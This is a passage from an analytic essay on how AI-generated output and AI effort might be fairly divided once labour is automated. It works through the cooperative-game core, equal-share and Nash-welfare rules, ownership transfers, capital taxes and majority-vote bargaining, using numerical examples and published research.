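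The four smallholders with automated fields, by contrast, can each grow 25 alone. If they pool their land on terms that none of them blocks, their agreement is good evidence of consent, because any of them could have refused without becoming poor. To tell the two cases apart, an AI would have to ask not only whether anyone wants to leave but also what each person would have to live on if they did.

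## The view that everyone should have an equal share to withdraw

After the gardens fail, a worker whose labour nobody needs has nothing to take with them if they leave. Some researchers would keep the stability test but use a rule to set what a departing group can take. Under an equal-share rule, if three people share an AI, any one of them can withdraw a third of it and any two can withdraw two thirds, regardless of what they own or produce.

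### From city budgets to AI

Computer scientists have applied the idea to public spending. *The Core of the Participatory Budgeting Problem* (Fain, Goel and Munagala, 2016) studies cities that let residents vote on how to spend part of the budget, and builds on a 1970 proof by the economist Duncan Foley. In this version, a group S of the n residents can block a spending plan if every member would prefer something the group could fund with |S|/n of the money.

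Suppose 51 of 100 residents want a library and 49 want a park. Funding only the option with the most votes would give the library the whole budget. Under the core, the 49 who want a park could withdraw 49% of the budget, so the park must get at least that much.

Fain and his co-authors show that giving each resident a hundredth of the money to spend can waste it. Suppose two equal camps each have a favourite project, which would give its supporters a utility of 0.6 if it got the whole budget. A third project would give everyone 0.4. If each camp funds its own favourite with its half of the budget, everyone ends up with 0.3. All of them would prefer to fund the third project, so together they block the separate plans. People can threaten to withdraw their equal share, but they usually do better by leaving it in the common budget.

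Fain, Munagala and Shah (2018), in *Fair Allocation of Indivisible Public Goods*, apply the fraction to utility instead of money, which also works for decisions with no budget to divide. Their condition defines the ex-ante core. Let N be everyone and u_i(p) be person i's utility from an outcome p. Then p is in the ex-ante core if no group S has an alternative p′ for which

(|S| / |N|) × u_i(p′) ≥ u_i(p)

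for every member of S, with strictly more for at least one of them. For a group of one, this means that each person gets at least 1/|N| of the utility they would get from their favourite outcome. For everyone together, it means that no alternative makes somebody better off and nobody worse off.

"Ex ante" means judging a lottery before the draw. If two people must choose between two outcomes and each outcome pleases only one of them, any fixed choice leaves one person with nothing, and that person blocks it. A coin toss passes the test because each person expects half of what they want, though an AI that can divide its effort between the two doesn't need a lottery.

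### One person wants A and two want B

Suppose one person wants an AI to work on project A and two want it to work on project B. Each person's utility is the fraction of the AI's effort spent on the project they want. Let p be the fraction spent on A.

- The person who wants A can withdraw 1/3, so p must be at least 1/3.
- The two who want B can together withdraw 2/3, so 1 − p must be at least 2/3.

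The only stable outcome is one third for A and two thirds for B. If shares instead depend on compute, and the person who wants A owns 98 of the 100 units while the other two own 1 each, then A must get at least 98% and B at least 2%, so A gets exactly 98%.

| Rule | Effort on A | Effort on B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote, or highest total utility | 0% | 100% |
| Best result for the worst-off person | 50% | 50% |
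| Core with equal shares | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Core with shares set by compute | 98% | 2% |

With equal shares, the value of a person's labour doesn't affect how much of the AI's effort they direct. If the two people who want B are workers and AI takes over their jobs, together they still direct two thirds of it. If shares are set by compute, they direct 2%, or nothing if they have to sell their units to buy food.

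The rule can also divide income. Suppose the three people in the workshop must agree on how to divide the 100 that the AI makes, and each cares only about their own money. If utility rises in proportion to income, each can insist on a third, so only an equal division is stable.

If utility is instead the square root of income, a promise of an equal share should specify whether each worker can withdraw a third of the money or a third of the utility. A worker who received all 100 would have a utility of 10. A third of that is 3.33, which takes an income of only 11.1. The division (44.4, 44.4, 11.1) therefore passes the utility test, but it fails the money test because the person with 11.1 could withdraw 33.3. Kroer and Peters (2026), in *Computing Lindahl Equilibrium for Public Goods with and without Funding Caps*, describe the utility version as much weaker and note that Ray Chaudhury and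 colleagues use it in their work on federated learning.

### Why maximising Nash welfare works

In the example with A and B, Nash welfare (the product of everyone's utilities) is p × (1 − p) × (1 − p), which is highest at p = 1/3, the stable outcome. The 2018 paper includes a short proof that the outcome with the highest Nash welfare is always stable when people can mix outcomes and their utilities are averages over the mixture.

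Suppose p has the highest Nash welfare, and we move a tiny fraction of the way from p towards an alternative p′. The percentage change in person i's utility is then proportional to u_i(p′)/u_i(p) − 1. If these percentage changes added up to more than zero, the product of utilities would rise, which is impossible because p maximises it. So for every alternative p′, the ratios u_i(p′)/u_i(p) add up to at most n.

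If a group S could block p, each of its members would have a ratio of at least n/|S|, and at least one would have more. Their ratios alone would then add up to more than n, so no such group exists. In the example, moving all effort to A gives ratios of 3, 0 and 0, and moving it all to B gives 0, 1.5 and 1.5, so the total is 3 in both cases.

Maximizing Nash welfare also gives everyone something whenever that is possible, since a single zero makes the product zero.

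### Writing a statement one token at a time

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Blair and Larson treat all the statements it could write as a tree, where each branch is a choice of token and each complete path is a statement. To estimate how much a person would like a statement, they prompt a model with that person's written opinion and multiply the probabilities the model assigns to the statement's tokens. They use the product as the person's utility for the statement.

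They then find the lottery over complete statements that has the highest Nash welfare, which by the proof above is in the ex-ante core. To draw from this lottery while writing, the model picks each token in proportion to the total probability of the statements that continue with it. Suppose the best lottery gives 30% and 20% to two statements beginning with "Tax", and 50% to one beginning with "Share". The model writes "Tax" half the time, and it then completes the first statement with probability 30/50, or 60%. The first statement therefore appears 30% of the time, as in the lottery.

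Blair and Larson tested for blocking on their toy tree of 81 statements. They gave each coalition a share of the probability equal to its share of the people, then calculated the largest factor by which the coalition could multiply every member's utility at once. A coalition can block if this factor is above 1. For example, if an AI split its effort evenly between A and B, the two people who want B would each have a utility of 1/2 but could secure 2/3, a factor of 1.33.

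The experimenters started with simulated people who had no preference between tokens, then made them more opinionated by raising a polarisation setting. The proof guaranteed that nobody could block the Nash lottery, so the results for the two rival policies are more informative. As polarisation rose, picking statements at random became steadily easier to block, and always writing the statement with the highest total utility became very easy to block. A minority can lose more from an AI that maximises total utility when people disagree more sharply.

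A real statement has far too many possible versions to list. With three options per token, 20 tokens already allow about 3.5 billion. Blair and Larson therefore suggest choosing several tokens at a time from a limited set, so the guarantee covers only the statements in that set. Equal shares give people no protection from whoever chooses the options, because the set might leave out a statement that everybody likes. Blair and Larson prove that the resulting loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit.

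The utilities are rough too. In a test with 42 people's opinions on abortion, the model's probabilities correlated only fairly weakly with their ratings of statements. Blair and Larson advise treating the output as material for discussion, not a binding decision. When they need a single statement instead of a lottery, they stop using the core and look for the statement that is best for the least satisfied person.

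### A good outcome without a say

Someone can benefit from a decision without influencing it. *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* repeats a story from research on courts about a woman who left angry because a judge had dismissed her traffic ticket without hearing her argument. The paper proposes measuring influence directly. Each of N people controls 1/N of the probability and can place it only on their favourite options. A person's decision share is the total probability that their favourites receive.

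Maximising Nash welfare based on utility can leave someone with no decision share. In the paper's proof, the first of two people values option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0.99, and the second values them at 0 and 1. If q is the probability of option 2, Nash welfare, the product of their utilities, is q − 0.01q². This is highest at q = 1, so option 2 is always chosen and the first person never gets their favourite.

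| | First person's utility | Second person's utility | First person's decision share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest Nash welfare | 0.99 | 1 | 0% |
| Equal decision shares | 0.995 | 0.5 | 50% |

The paper defines a procedural core, in which groups compare decision shares instead of utilities. The first person blocks the outcome in the top row because they could withdraw half of the decision. Maximising the product of decision shares always gives an outcome in the procedural core, and every outcome in that core gives each person control of a full 1/N of the decision.

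With equal decision shares, the first person in this example gains only 0.005, while the second loses 0.5. Equal shares can also leave everyone worse off. With the two camps in the city, they would split the budget between the two favourites and give everyone 0.3, while the compromise would give everyone 0.4. The paper accepts such losses because it treats representation as valuable in itself.

In the paper's experiments, equal decision shares usually reduced total utility only slightly. They achieved on average 97% of the highest possible total across 7,776 simulated cases, and 90% in a case built from the rankings of 50 real voters.

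A displaced worker with a comfortable income and no say would be in the first person's position. Many people would object to that even if the income were secure. But I would not accept a rule that forbids the compromise in the city, where people give up their favourites for something they all prefer. Letting people choose whether to trade their influence for a better result would allow that compromise.

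### Unequal budgets fit the same formula

The mathematics does not require equal shares. Foley's proof concerned a Lindahl equilibrium, an imaginary market in which each person has a budget and faces personal prices. At those prices, everyone chooses to buy the same mix of projects, and their combined payments for each funded project exactly cover its cost.

In the example, the person who wants A pays the full price of 1 per unit of A, and the two who want B each pay 0.5 per unit of B. If each of the three has a budget of 1/3, together they buy 1/3 of a unit of A and 2/3 of a unit of B. If the person who wants A has 0.98 and the other two have 0.01 each, then at the same prices they buy 0.98 of a unit of A and 0.02 of a unit of B. These prices are used only to calculate the outcome, and nobody actually pays them.

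Kroer and Peters let each person i have any positive budget B_i. When projects have no spending limits and utility rises in proportion to spending, the equilibrium maximises the product of everyone's utilities, with each person's utility u_i raised to the power B_i. If the budgets add up to 1, each person gets at least B_i times the utility they would have if all the money went to their favourite project. They also show how to compute the equilibrium efficiently when projects have spending limits, a problem that had been open since 2016.

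Somebody could therefore switch an AI built on this formula from one share per person to one share per chip by editing a list of numbers, and its outcomes would be in the core before and after the change. Unequal weights already appear in work on training AI. *Who Should We Listen to More?* (Ding, Gao and colleagues, 2026) uses a welfare formula to decide whose preferences to spend a limited budget of human feedback on, and lets the application's designer give a chosen group more weight. The paper's example, a teaching assistant that favours students who like guided questions, seems harmless, but a designer could use the same setting to favour paying customers.

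### Small shares and urgent needs

One person's share of a decision by eight billion people is tiny. By Restrepo's estimates, an equal share of today's computing power performs far less computation than one human brain. But the share grows with total computing power, while wages in his model stop growing, so the share would eventually be worth far more than any wage.

People with common interests can also combine their shares. If 90% of people worked for a living and wanted the same thing, they could insist on 90% of the AI's effort. Small shares are a bigger problem for people with unusual needs, such as patients with a rare disease.

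The ex-ante core also ignores how urgent a need is. Suppose project A is a treatment that would save one person's life and project B is a better video game for the other two. Multiplying the patient's utilities by 1,000 scales both sides of the patient's blocking condition equally, so A still gets one third. Maximising total utility would give A everything. One advantage of ignoring urgency is that nobody can gain by exaggerating how strongly they feel.

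However, people can gain by lying about what they want. Fain and colleagues describe a person who gets a utility of 1/3 from a common project and 2/3 from a private one, while everyone else wants only the common project. With three people, if that person answers honestly, all the effort goes to the common project and they get 1/3. If they claim to want only the private project, a third of the effort moves there and they get 4/9, while the utility of each of the other two falls from 1 to 2/3. The gain from lying shrinks as more people join, but it does not shrink in another of their examples, where most people are indifferent.

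Harmful decisions cause a different problem, because a group choosing where a harm should fall could put it on people outside the group (Cookson, Ebadian and colleagues, 2026, *Proportional Fairness for Harmful Decisions*). Suppose an AI must pick one of three cooling systems for the data centre, and each would spare one person's garden and dry out the other two. Every lottery over the three leaves somebody with at least a two-thirds chance of losing their garden. In a similar case with 1,000 people, guaranteeing each person one thousandth of the decision would still allow a 99.9% chance of the outcome that person most wants to avoid. Cookson and colleagues propose two new versions of the core for such cases, but one can break even this weak guarantee, and the other doesn't match the usual core for dividing up chores. A right to the water would protect a person's garden better than an equal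 share of the decision.

### Why would the owner stay?

A compute owner may still reject an outcome that is stable under equal shares. In the workshop, the owner can make 100 alone but gets 33.3 from an equal division. That division counts as stable only on the assumption that the owner would leave with a third of the AI. An owner who can leave with all of it gains 66.7 by leaving.

City budgets avoid this difficulty because residents cannot take back the taxes they have already paid. A jointly owned AI might work the same way, but a private data centre would not, unless someone first required its owner to share control.

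The amount under shared control also matters. Suppose the three people share equally only part of the 100 and the owner keeps the rest.

| Amount shared equally | Owner | Each worker | What the owner would gain by leaving with everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 33.3 | 33.3 | 66.7 |
| 30 | 80 | 10 | 20 |
| 10 | 93.3 | 3.3 | 6.7 |

If leaving costs the owner more than the amount in the last column, the division is also stable in the ordinary sense. A modest shared fund is therefore much easier to sustain than shared control of everything.

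Supporters of equal shares can reply that the ordinary core also depends on enforced rules, starting with the owner's title to the machine. When a court enforced each worker's right to 10, the core became (80, 10, 10), the same division as sharing 30 equally. An equal share is no more artificial than a title deed, so a defender of the ordinary core can't dismiss it as just a stipulation without explaining why property should count.

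I think this reply answers the charge of artificiality, but it does less to show that equal shares would last. Courts, police and long habit already support title deeds, while an equal share in someone else's AI would need new support against the person who controls the machine. Giving people their own compute would make the share real, but it would change who owns what as well as the test. Until something like that happens, an AI that aims at the ex-ante core applies a principle of equal influence, and the people it serves still need a way to make the owner respect that principle.

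The rule also has to specify who counts as a person. If each copy of an AI system had a share, whoever could run the most copies would control most of the decision, and shares would again depend on compute.

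## The view that ownership should be changed first

Under the equal-share rule, a worker can withdraw part of a machine that still belongs to somebody else. Some economists would instead give the worker ownership of part of the machine. They think a stable division is only as fair as the endowments behind it, so if the core gives too little to people who live by work, a society should change what those people own and then let them bargain as before.

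In the automated workshop, while the gardens still yield 1 each, the only stable division is (100, 1, 1). If a tenth of the machine, enough to make 10, is transferred from the owner to each worker, the owner can make 80 alone and each worker can make 11. Nobody gains by combining, so the only division in the core is (80, 11, 11).

A guaranteed minimum of 10 gave the workers almost as much, but the owner could block it by leaving with a machine that made 100. Now the owner can leave with only 80. If the owner offers a worker 5, the worker can leave with a tenth of the machine and make 11. The workers' labour is still useless, but they now have the same protection as the smallholders whose fields a machine can farm.

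### The second welfare theorem

The second welfare theorem gives a general version of this result. For any efficient allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain unless somebody else loses, there is some redistribution of endowments after which competitive markets will produce it. Competitive outcomes lie in the core, so the redistribution also makes the allocation stable. For example, giving each worker 33 of the machine's output makes an equal division of the 102 stable, because everyone can then make 34 alone and the owner no longer has a reason to block equal shares.

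*Post-AGI Economies* (Perrier, 2026) gives the theorem's conditions as convex preferences, convex production and continuity. Preferences are convex if someone who is indifferent between two baskets of goods likes a mixture of them at least as much as either one. Convex production rules out economies of scale, so half the inputs must yield at least half the output. Continuity means that a tiny change in a basket doesn't make someone's ranking of it jump. The redistribution must also not depend on what people do afterwards, or they would change their behaviour to gain from it.

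AI fits the condition on production poorly, because a company pays the huge cost of training a model once and can then copy it onto any hardware. Suppose a fraction s of the machine makes 100 × s², so that a tenth of it makes only 1. A worker who leaves with a tenth now has 2, counting the garden, instead of 11. But the other two people would make only 81 with the remaining nine tenths, so the most a worker can get in the core rises from 11 to 20. Economies of scale therefore reduce what a worker can live on with a small share of the machine but improve their bargaining position, until the owner can build a replacement for the missing piece.

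Perrier proves that the standard form of the theorem needs further conditions once AI systems are more capable than the institutions that govern them. One is that nobody manipulates people's preferences after the redistribution and before they trade. For example, a worker might receive a tenth of the machine, and an AI might then persuade them that they would rather have a cruise. The sale would go through like any other, and the economy would reach an outcome that the redistribution was not meant to produce.

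### Why inequality used to correct itself

The distribution of capital matters more if capital will soon earn nearly all income. Trammell and Patel argue that it will in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, a December 2025 essay. They start from the economist Thomas Piketty's 2013 claim that inequality tends to grow without limit because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because capital and labour were complements then. A worker with two hands has little use for a third hammer, so as the rich accumulated capital, the returns on it fell and wages rose.

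An invented economy with ten workers shows how much this matters. In the first row, machines need workers, and output is 4 × machines × workers / (machines + workers). In the second row, a machine does the same job as a worker, and output is machines + workers. Under competition, each machine and each worker earns what one more would add to output.

| | 10 machines: owners' income | 10 machines: workers' income | 30 machines: owners' income | 30 machines: workers' income |
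|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines need workers | 10 | 10 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| Machines replace workers | 10 | 10 | 30 | 10 |

When machines need workers, tripling the number of machines reduces the owners' total income and more than doubles the workers'. When machines replace workers, all of the gain goes to the owners. There is good evidence that the first case describes the past. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies, which found that capital does not easily substitute for labour, at least in the United States. They expect the second case to describe the future because robots and computers will be able to do the work that used to hold production back.

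From then on, the wealth gap keeps widening in favour of anyone who saves more or earns a higher return, and no rise in wages offsets it. Suppose the owner's 80 grows by 10% a year and each worker's 10 grows by 5%. After 30 years the owner has about 1,396 and each worker about 43, so a worker's share of the total has dropped from 10% to 3%. But the amount the core guarantees each worker has risen from 10 to 43. This is a serious reply to anyone who objects only to the growing gap. The gap would matter more if the owner used that wealth to outbid the workers for land or to buy influence over the law.

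### Who owns capital now

The Gini coefficient is a measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. Trammell and Patel report a coefficient of 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution and 0.75 for wealth. If everybody's wealth consisted of shares in one fund that owned all capital, full automation would raise the income coefficient to about 0.75. The highest income coefficient on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

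They expect the real result to be worse, because people with little wealth own the wrong kind. About half the wealth of the poorer half of Americans is real estate, and an ordinary house in Kansas City is no use for making chips or robots. The coefficient for share ownership is above 0.9. In 2022, 42% of Americans owned no stocks at all, and about a quarter had no wealth or were in debt.

The most promising companies were also closed to small investors. Trammell and Patel wrote that someone with a 401(k), an American workplace pension account, cannot invest directly in Elon Musk's company xAI, "but the sultan of Oman can". Private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8% in 2000 to 19%.

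That part of the essay needs updating. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026 (Anthropic, 2026). In the offering, it and some of its shareholders sold about $93.5 billion of shares at $83 each. Revell (2026) points out in *Anthropic makes stock market debut* that index funds should in time bring the stock into 401(k) plans. About 15% of the shares in the offering went to individual investors, according to Yicai's *Anthropic IPO中约15%股份售予散户投资者* (2026). That comes to roughly $14 billion. Anthropic sold nearly twice as much, $26 billion, in a private placement with seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

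The listing shows that a leading AI company may still want the public's money, so such companies needn't stay closed to ordinary investors. It helps people with no savings to invest much less. It also came late. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May 2026, and the growth up to then had gone to them, the founders and the employees.

### Taxing capital everywhere

Trammell and Patel conclude that governments should tax capital at rates that rise steeply with wealth, and tax large inheritances in particular. They think almost nothing else would keep wealth, and income before tax, from becoming extremely unequal. A tax on land and other natural resources would be easier to collect, but it could raise at most about 5% of income, because that is all those resources earn.

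A consumption tax could equalise living standards, but it would leave the machines with the same owners, and Trammell and Patel want to spread power as well as income. They say that if equal incomes were the only goal, the state might as well own all the capital and share out the returns. AI-run firms could still compete with one another, so such an economy wouldn't need central planning.

That alternative shows why income is a poor guide to protection. If the state owned the workshop's machine and divided the 102 equally, each person would receive 34. But someone who left would have only a garden. As in the commune, each person's protection would depend on how many people had to agree before the state could change the division.

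### What a worker could take along

Several policies could give each worker in the workshop an income of 11. The tax or public fund in the table takes 30% of what the machine makes and pays 10 to each of the three people, so the owner ends up with 80.

| Policy | A worker's income | A worker's income after leaving | Who could end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash from a tax on compute | 11 | 1 | Whoever sets the tax |
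| Cash from a tax on tokens | 11, perhaps falling | 1 | Whoever sets the tax |
| A public fund that owns 30% of the machine | 11 | 1 | Whoever controls the fund |
| An account holding a tenth of the machine in the worker's name | 11 | 11, if courts uphold the title | Whoever can void the title |
| A personal allotment of a tenth of the compute | 11 | 11, if the worker can run it elsewhere | Whoever can seize it or cut its power |

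A transfer can give workers the same income as ownership, but it does not raise their outside option if others can stop it. If the owner can escape the tax by leaving, the owner can get 100 alone and the core is still (100, 1, 1). A tax that followed the owner everywhere, with payments that followed the workers, would work like ownership, so the difference is one of degree. A government can end a cash payment just by not paying it, but to empty an account it has to take somebody's property.

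The form of a holding matters too. A shareholder in an AI company can't take chips out of its data centre, but can sell the shares while there is a market for them. Likewise, a compute allotment might be chips kept at home or credit that a cloud company can cancel.

The survey *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, September 2026) compares most of these policies in a single model. In the model, output requires hardware (physical capital, including chips and robots) and cognitive work, which people or AI software can supply. Once AI can do every essential task, hardware becomes the scarce input because software is easy to copy. Hardware's share of income then approaches 100%, while the shares of labour and software approach zero.

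In that limit, the distribution of income depends only on who owns the hardware and how much of its income governments redistribute. A tax at rate t, with the revenue paid out equally, multiplies the gaps between people's incomes by 1 − t and the variance by (1 − t)². In the workshop, ignoring the gardens, a 30% tax reduces the gap between the owner and a worker from 100 to 70 and the variance to 49% of what it was.

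The model gives the direction of each effect, and its figures for today's inequality come from Trammell and Patel. Of the policies that Growiec and colleagues compare, only universal basic capital, which gives everyone some capital, makes endowments more equal. Taxing capital or compute, or auctioning permits to build robots and compute, reduces income inequality but leaves ownership unchanged.

A tax on tokens helps at first, but its effect fades as software's share of income falls. This result assumes that tokens are pure software. But the price of a token also covers chips and electricity, so part of a token tax would fall on hardware and last longer than the model implies.

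Another weakness of fixed cash payments is that they shrink as a share of output when the economy grows. A worker's payment of 10 is a tenth of what the machine makes today. If output doubles five times, to 3,200, the same payment is 0.3% of it, while owning a tenth of the machine would pay 320. A government could tie the payment to capital income, but Growiec and colleagues expect owners to lobby for the payment to grow more slowly.

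### If the machine moves abroad

An owner who dislikes a tax may move the machine to a country without one. Trammell and Patel think full automation will make this easier, because a robot factory doesn't need a skilled workforce nearby. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, one country raises its tax, and all new investment goes to the other. The low-tax country will have twice as much capital as the high-tax one after about a decade at a 5% return, or after a year at a 100% return.

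They propose a tax that every country would collect, and they admit that this would be hard to arrange. Countries can pressure today's tax havens because those havens are small, but a haven full of self-replicating factories might soon outgrow the countries trying to punish it.

Capital flight is a stronger objection to a yearly tax than to a change of ownership. Once each worker holds a tenth of the machine, an owner who emigrates can take only the remaining 80. The danger is that the owner leaves after the transfer is announced but before it happens. Growiec and colleagues describe one proposal that would base companies' contributions to a capital fund on their sales in a country, so that moving the data centre wouldn't reduce what they owed.

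None of this helps workers whose country has no machine to redistribute. In the model, they fare the same whether foreigners or autonomous AI systems collect the income. If their government had the money, it could still buy shares abroad.

### Whether anyone would still build

The second objection is that people will build fewer machines if governments take part of what machines earn. Coordination between countries doesn't solve this because, as Albrecht points out, savers can escape even a global tax by spending their money instead of investing it. He also sees a tension in the essay. Capital can grow explosively only if people readily supply more of it when it pays, but then they will also readily supply less when governments tax it.

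Trammell and Patel accept that a capital tax would do more damage than it does today, because saving less would slow growth permanently. Suppose the machine earns 10% on its value, everybody spends their share of a 30% tax on those earnings, and the owner reinvests the rest. Output then grows by 7% a year instead of 10%. After 30 years, output that started at 100 reaches about 761, compared with 1,745 without the tax.

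That is a large loss, but the workers don't bear it. Each gets a tenth of 761, or 76, and without the tax they would get nothing from the machine. Albrecht's warning that a capital tax hurts workers applies while machines still raise their wages. Under full automation, a worker who opposed the tax to protect growth would give up 76, and the gains from that growth would go to somebody else.

To raise the money with less damage, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, recommend taxing consumption at a constant rate as labour income disappears. This tax falls equally on spending now and later, so it doesn't discourage saving. It also reduces what existing wealth can buy, by a fifth if the tax adds 25% to prices. They would also heavily tax rents, meaning returns above what was needed to get an investment made.

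But an owner who reinvests everything pays no consumption tax for the time being, and Trammell and Patel fear that the rich would put off spending until a government cut the rate. The tax also fails if AI systems come to use resources for purposes other than human consumption. For that stage, Korinek and Lockwood propose taxing the capital of autonomous AI directly. They compare this to harvesting a growing stock, where taking more now leaves less later. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly tax rate equals the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%.

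A single transfer of existing machines would distort nothing if it came as a surprise and nobody expected another, but that is hard to arrange. Korinek and Lockwood set aside a direct tax on initial capital because a government can't easily promise never to repeat it, and because critics would call it expropriation.

### Selling the share

Suppose both workers receive their tenth of the machine, sell it for 50 and spend the money within five years. The core is then (100, 1, 1) again. Some workers would sell because they were poor or impatient, and others because a salesman or an AI talked them into it.

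Growiec and colleagues would therefore make the holdings non-transferable. Trammell and Patel mention a limit on how fast people may spend their assets, which they admit is almost unheard of today. Both measures restrict what people can do with their property, and a holding that nobody can sell is worth less in an emergency. But to protect its holder, a share only needs to keep paying income and be usable elsewhere. The workers could be allowed to rent out their tenth a year at a time, or move it to another operator, but not to sell it.

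A subtler form of selling is harder to prevent. If large investors earn higher returns than small ones, people gain by handing their capital to a big fund in exchange for a promised share of the profits. The workers might earn 12 that way instead of 10, but they would have traded a machine they could take with them for a promise that someone else has to keep.

### The owner's veto

The most awkward objection to having an AI aim at the core is that the transfer itself fails the core's test. Moving from (100, 1, 1) to (80, 11, 11) takes 20 from the owner, who can make 100 alone and so will block it. An AI that took current ownership as fixed would side with the owner against a reform, and after the reform it would defend the workers' new holdings just as firmly.

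One reply is that AI creates enough new output to compensate those who lose from it. Jackson and Kanik (2026), in *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, show this in a model where AI replaces some workers, is built by others, and makes the rest more productive. Taxes on the winners can leave every group of workers better off than before AI. If a single company controls AI, a tax on its profits at first raises too little to compensate displaced workers, but later raises enough. In the competitive version of the model, the winners are mostly the engineers who build AI, so we can infer little from that version about owners of machines.

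In the workshop, the owner got at most 8 before AI and would have 80 after the transfer. This makes the transfer seem reasonable, but it doesn't make the owner agree, because an owner who already has the machine compares 80 with 100.

A better reply is to change ownership before anyone knows how valuable the machine will be. Suppose that, while the workshop still needs workers, everyone thinks there is a 10% chance that the machine will be an AI that makes 100, and that otherwise it will make nothing. The right to a tenth of its output is then worth about 1 for each year it covers. A worker who earns 4 can afford that, and the owner can sell at that price without expecting to lose. If the chance rises to 90%, the price rises to about 9, which the worker can't afford.

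The owner sells willingly in the early purchase, so nobody has to override a veto. For much the same reason, Korinek and Lockwood recommend preparing with public investment funds and universal basic capital, which they describe as insurance against uncertainty about where AI is heading. A fund can now buy shares in Anthropic on the open market, but at a price that already reflects high hopes for AI. People with no savings will need a government to buy on their behalf while it can still tax wages to pay for the shares. Even then, the purchase protects them only if the owner still honours it once the machine works.

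## Do votes and resistance still count when work does not?

A government needs a reason to tax owners or to buy shares for people who have no savings. In a democracy, the obvious reason is that those people vote. Workers whose labour adds nothing still outnumber owners, and they can protest or refuse to obey. Economists have calculated what a vote could be worth to somebody who produces nothing, but pessimists doubt that it would keep this value once governments no longer needed most of their citizens.

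### A majority that can tax

*Power and Taxes* (Kurz and Aumann, 1977) models a democracy that sets taxes by majority vote. A majority can tax everyone else at any rate up to 100%, but it can't simply take their income, because each person keeps a basic right to resist. As Osborne describes the model, people can destroy what they own before the majority gets it, for example by going on strike.

Each group announces what it would do if talks failed, but no group carries out its threat, because everyone then agrees on a settlement. The settlement gives each person their Shapley value, the average of what they add as people join in random order. Aumann, Kurz and Neyman (1987) explain in *Power and Public Goods* that a group should choose the threat that makes the gap between its own payoff and its opponents' payoff as large as possible, so lowering the opponents' payoff helps as much as raising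 its own.

In the automated workshop, while the gardens still yield something, the three people have incomes of 100, 1 and 1. Any two of them are a majority. If two act against the third, the third person destroys his or her own income, and the pair has only what its two members make.

| Who acts together | What they end up with if talks fail |
|---|---|
| One person | 0 |
| The owner and one worker | 101 |
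| Both workers | 2 |
| All three | 102 |

The owner adds nothing when arriving first, 101 when arriving second and 102 − 2 = 100 when arriving last, which averages 67. The two workers split the remaining 35 equally, so each gets 17.5. Nearly all of a worker's share comes from the one order in six in which the owner arrives first and that worker second. The worker's vote then gives the owner's side a majority, which saves 101 from destruction.

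If the gardens fail as well, the owner gets 66.7 and each worker 16.7. These workers got nothing under the core, the Shapley value, the nucleolus and Nash bargaining when all that counted was what people could produce.

The same figures result if everyone keeps half their income and puts the other half into a pool, which they share equally. The owner keeps 50 and each worker keeps 0.5, and everyone gets 17 from the pool.

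For a large population, Osborne gives a formula that covers this rule and some others. If a group needs a fraction α of the votes to impose taxes, the tax rate is

(1 − α) / (1 − γα),

where γ is 0 if utility rises in proportion to money and 1/2 if it rises with the square root of money. With a simple majority, α is 1/2 and the rate is 50% in the proportional case, as in the workshop. With square-root utility it is 67%, because people who would suffer badly from losing everything give up more to avoid that risk. Kurz and Aumann's general result is that the marginal rate, the tax on one more unit of income, is always at least 50%. A constitution that required a two-thirds majority would cut the rate in the proportional case to 33%.

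### Why the core leaves votes out

The settlement (67, 17.5, 17.5) is outside the core because the owner and one worker receive 84.5 between them but could keep 101 by voting together against the other worker. The only division that gives every pair at least its worth is (100, 1, 1). The two workers can't block it, because the owner would destroy the 100 before they could take it.

If nobody could destroy anything, any two of the three people could vote themselves the whole 102. No division would then be stable, just as when three people share one unit by majority vote. The Shapley value would give each person 34. Osborne (1979), in *An Analysis of Power in Exchange Economies*, finds the same equality for a class of large economies in which a majority can take everything and the minority can do nothing about it.

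| Share of their own income that people can destroy | Owner's Shapley value | Each worker's Shapley value | Divisions in the core |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 67 | 17.5 | only (100, 1, 1) |
| Half | 50.5 | 25.8 | none |
| None | 34 | 34 | none |

Votes therefore improve what the workers can expect from bargaining, but the core still guarantees them nothing. An AI that tested divisions against the core would accept either only the untaxed division or none at all.

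Resistance has a similar effect. If the workers have no votes but could wreck the machine by both acting together, the same bargaining procedure gives the owner 66.7 and each worker 17.7, almost exactly what they would get with votes. The core is again only (100, 1, 1), since wrecking the machine would leave the workers with the gardens they already had. The two results differ because the bargaining settlement depends partly on the damage a group could do, while the core depends only on what the group could gain by leaving.

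If Rawls is right about threats, the fact that threats produced (67, 17.5, 17.5) does not make it just. It is better understood as a rough forecast. Osborne considers the method behind it less well supported when people can't transfer utility freely, though in 1984 he knew of no other that came close to capturing bargaining among so many groups.

### Can an owner destroy a data centre?

How much the workers can expect depends on whether the owner can credibly threaten to withhold what is being taxed. In Osborne's model, under simple majority rule, the marginal tax rate on land is 100% because a majority that seizes a field can grow the crop itself, while the rate on labour can fall below 50%.

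A government can seize some parts of a data centre more easily than others. Police can seize the building, the chips and the power supply, much as they could seize a field. But the owner could delete the trained model first, or refuse to hand over the passwords. Chips also wear out or become obsolete, so an owner who stopped replacing them would leave the majority with little after a few years. Open-weight models weaken the owner's threat to delete or withhold the model, because a government that held the chips could run a downloaded model on them.

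Osborne's 1979 thesis also considers a much weaker majority, which can take only the goods that people try to trade. Anyone can avoid the tax by living on what they already have. In today's economy the majority could still tax a great deal, because hardly anyone could live well without trading. But under these rules, an owner whose AI made everything the owner wanted would need neither workers nor the consent of voters, and could keep the full 100 by not trading.

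### Votes on things that everyone shares

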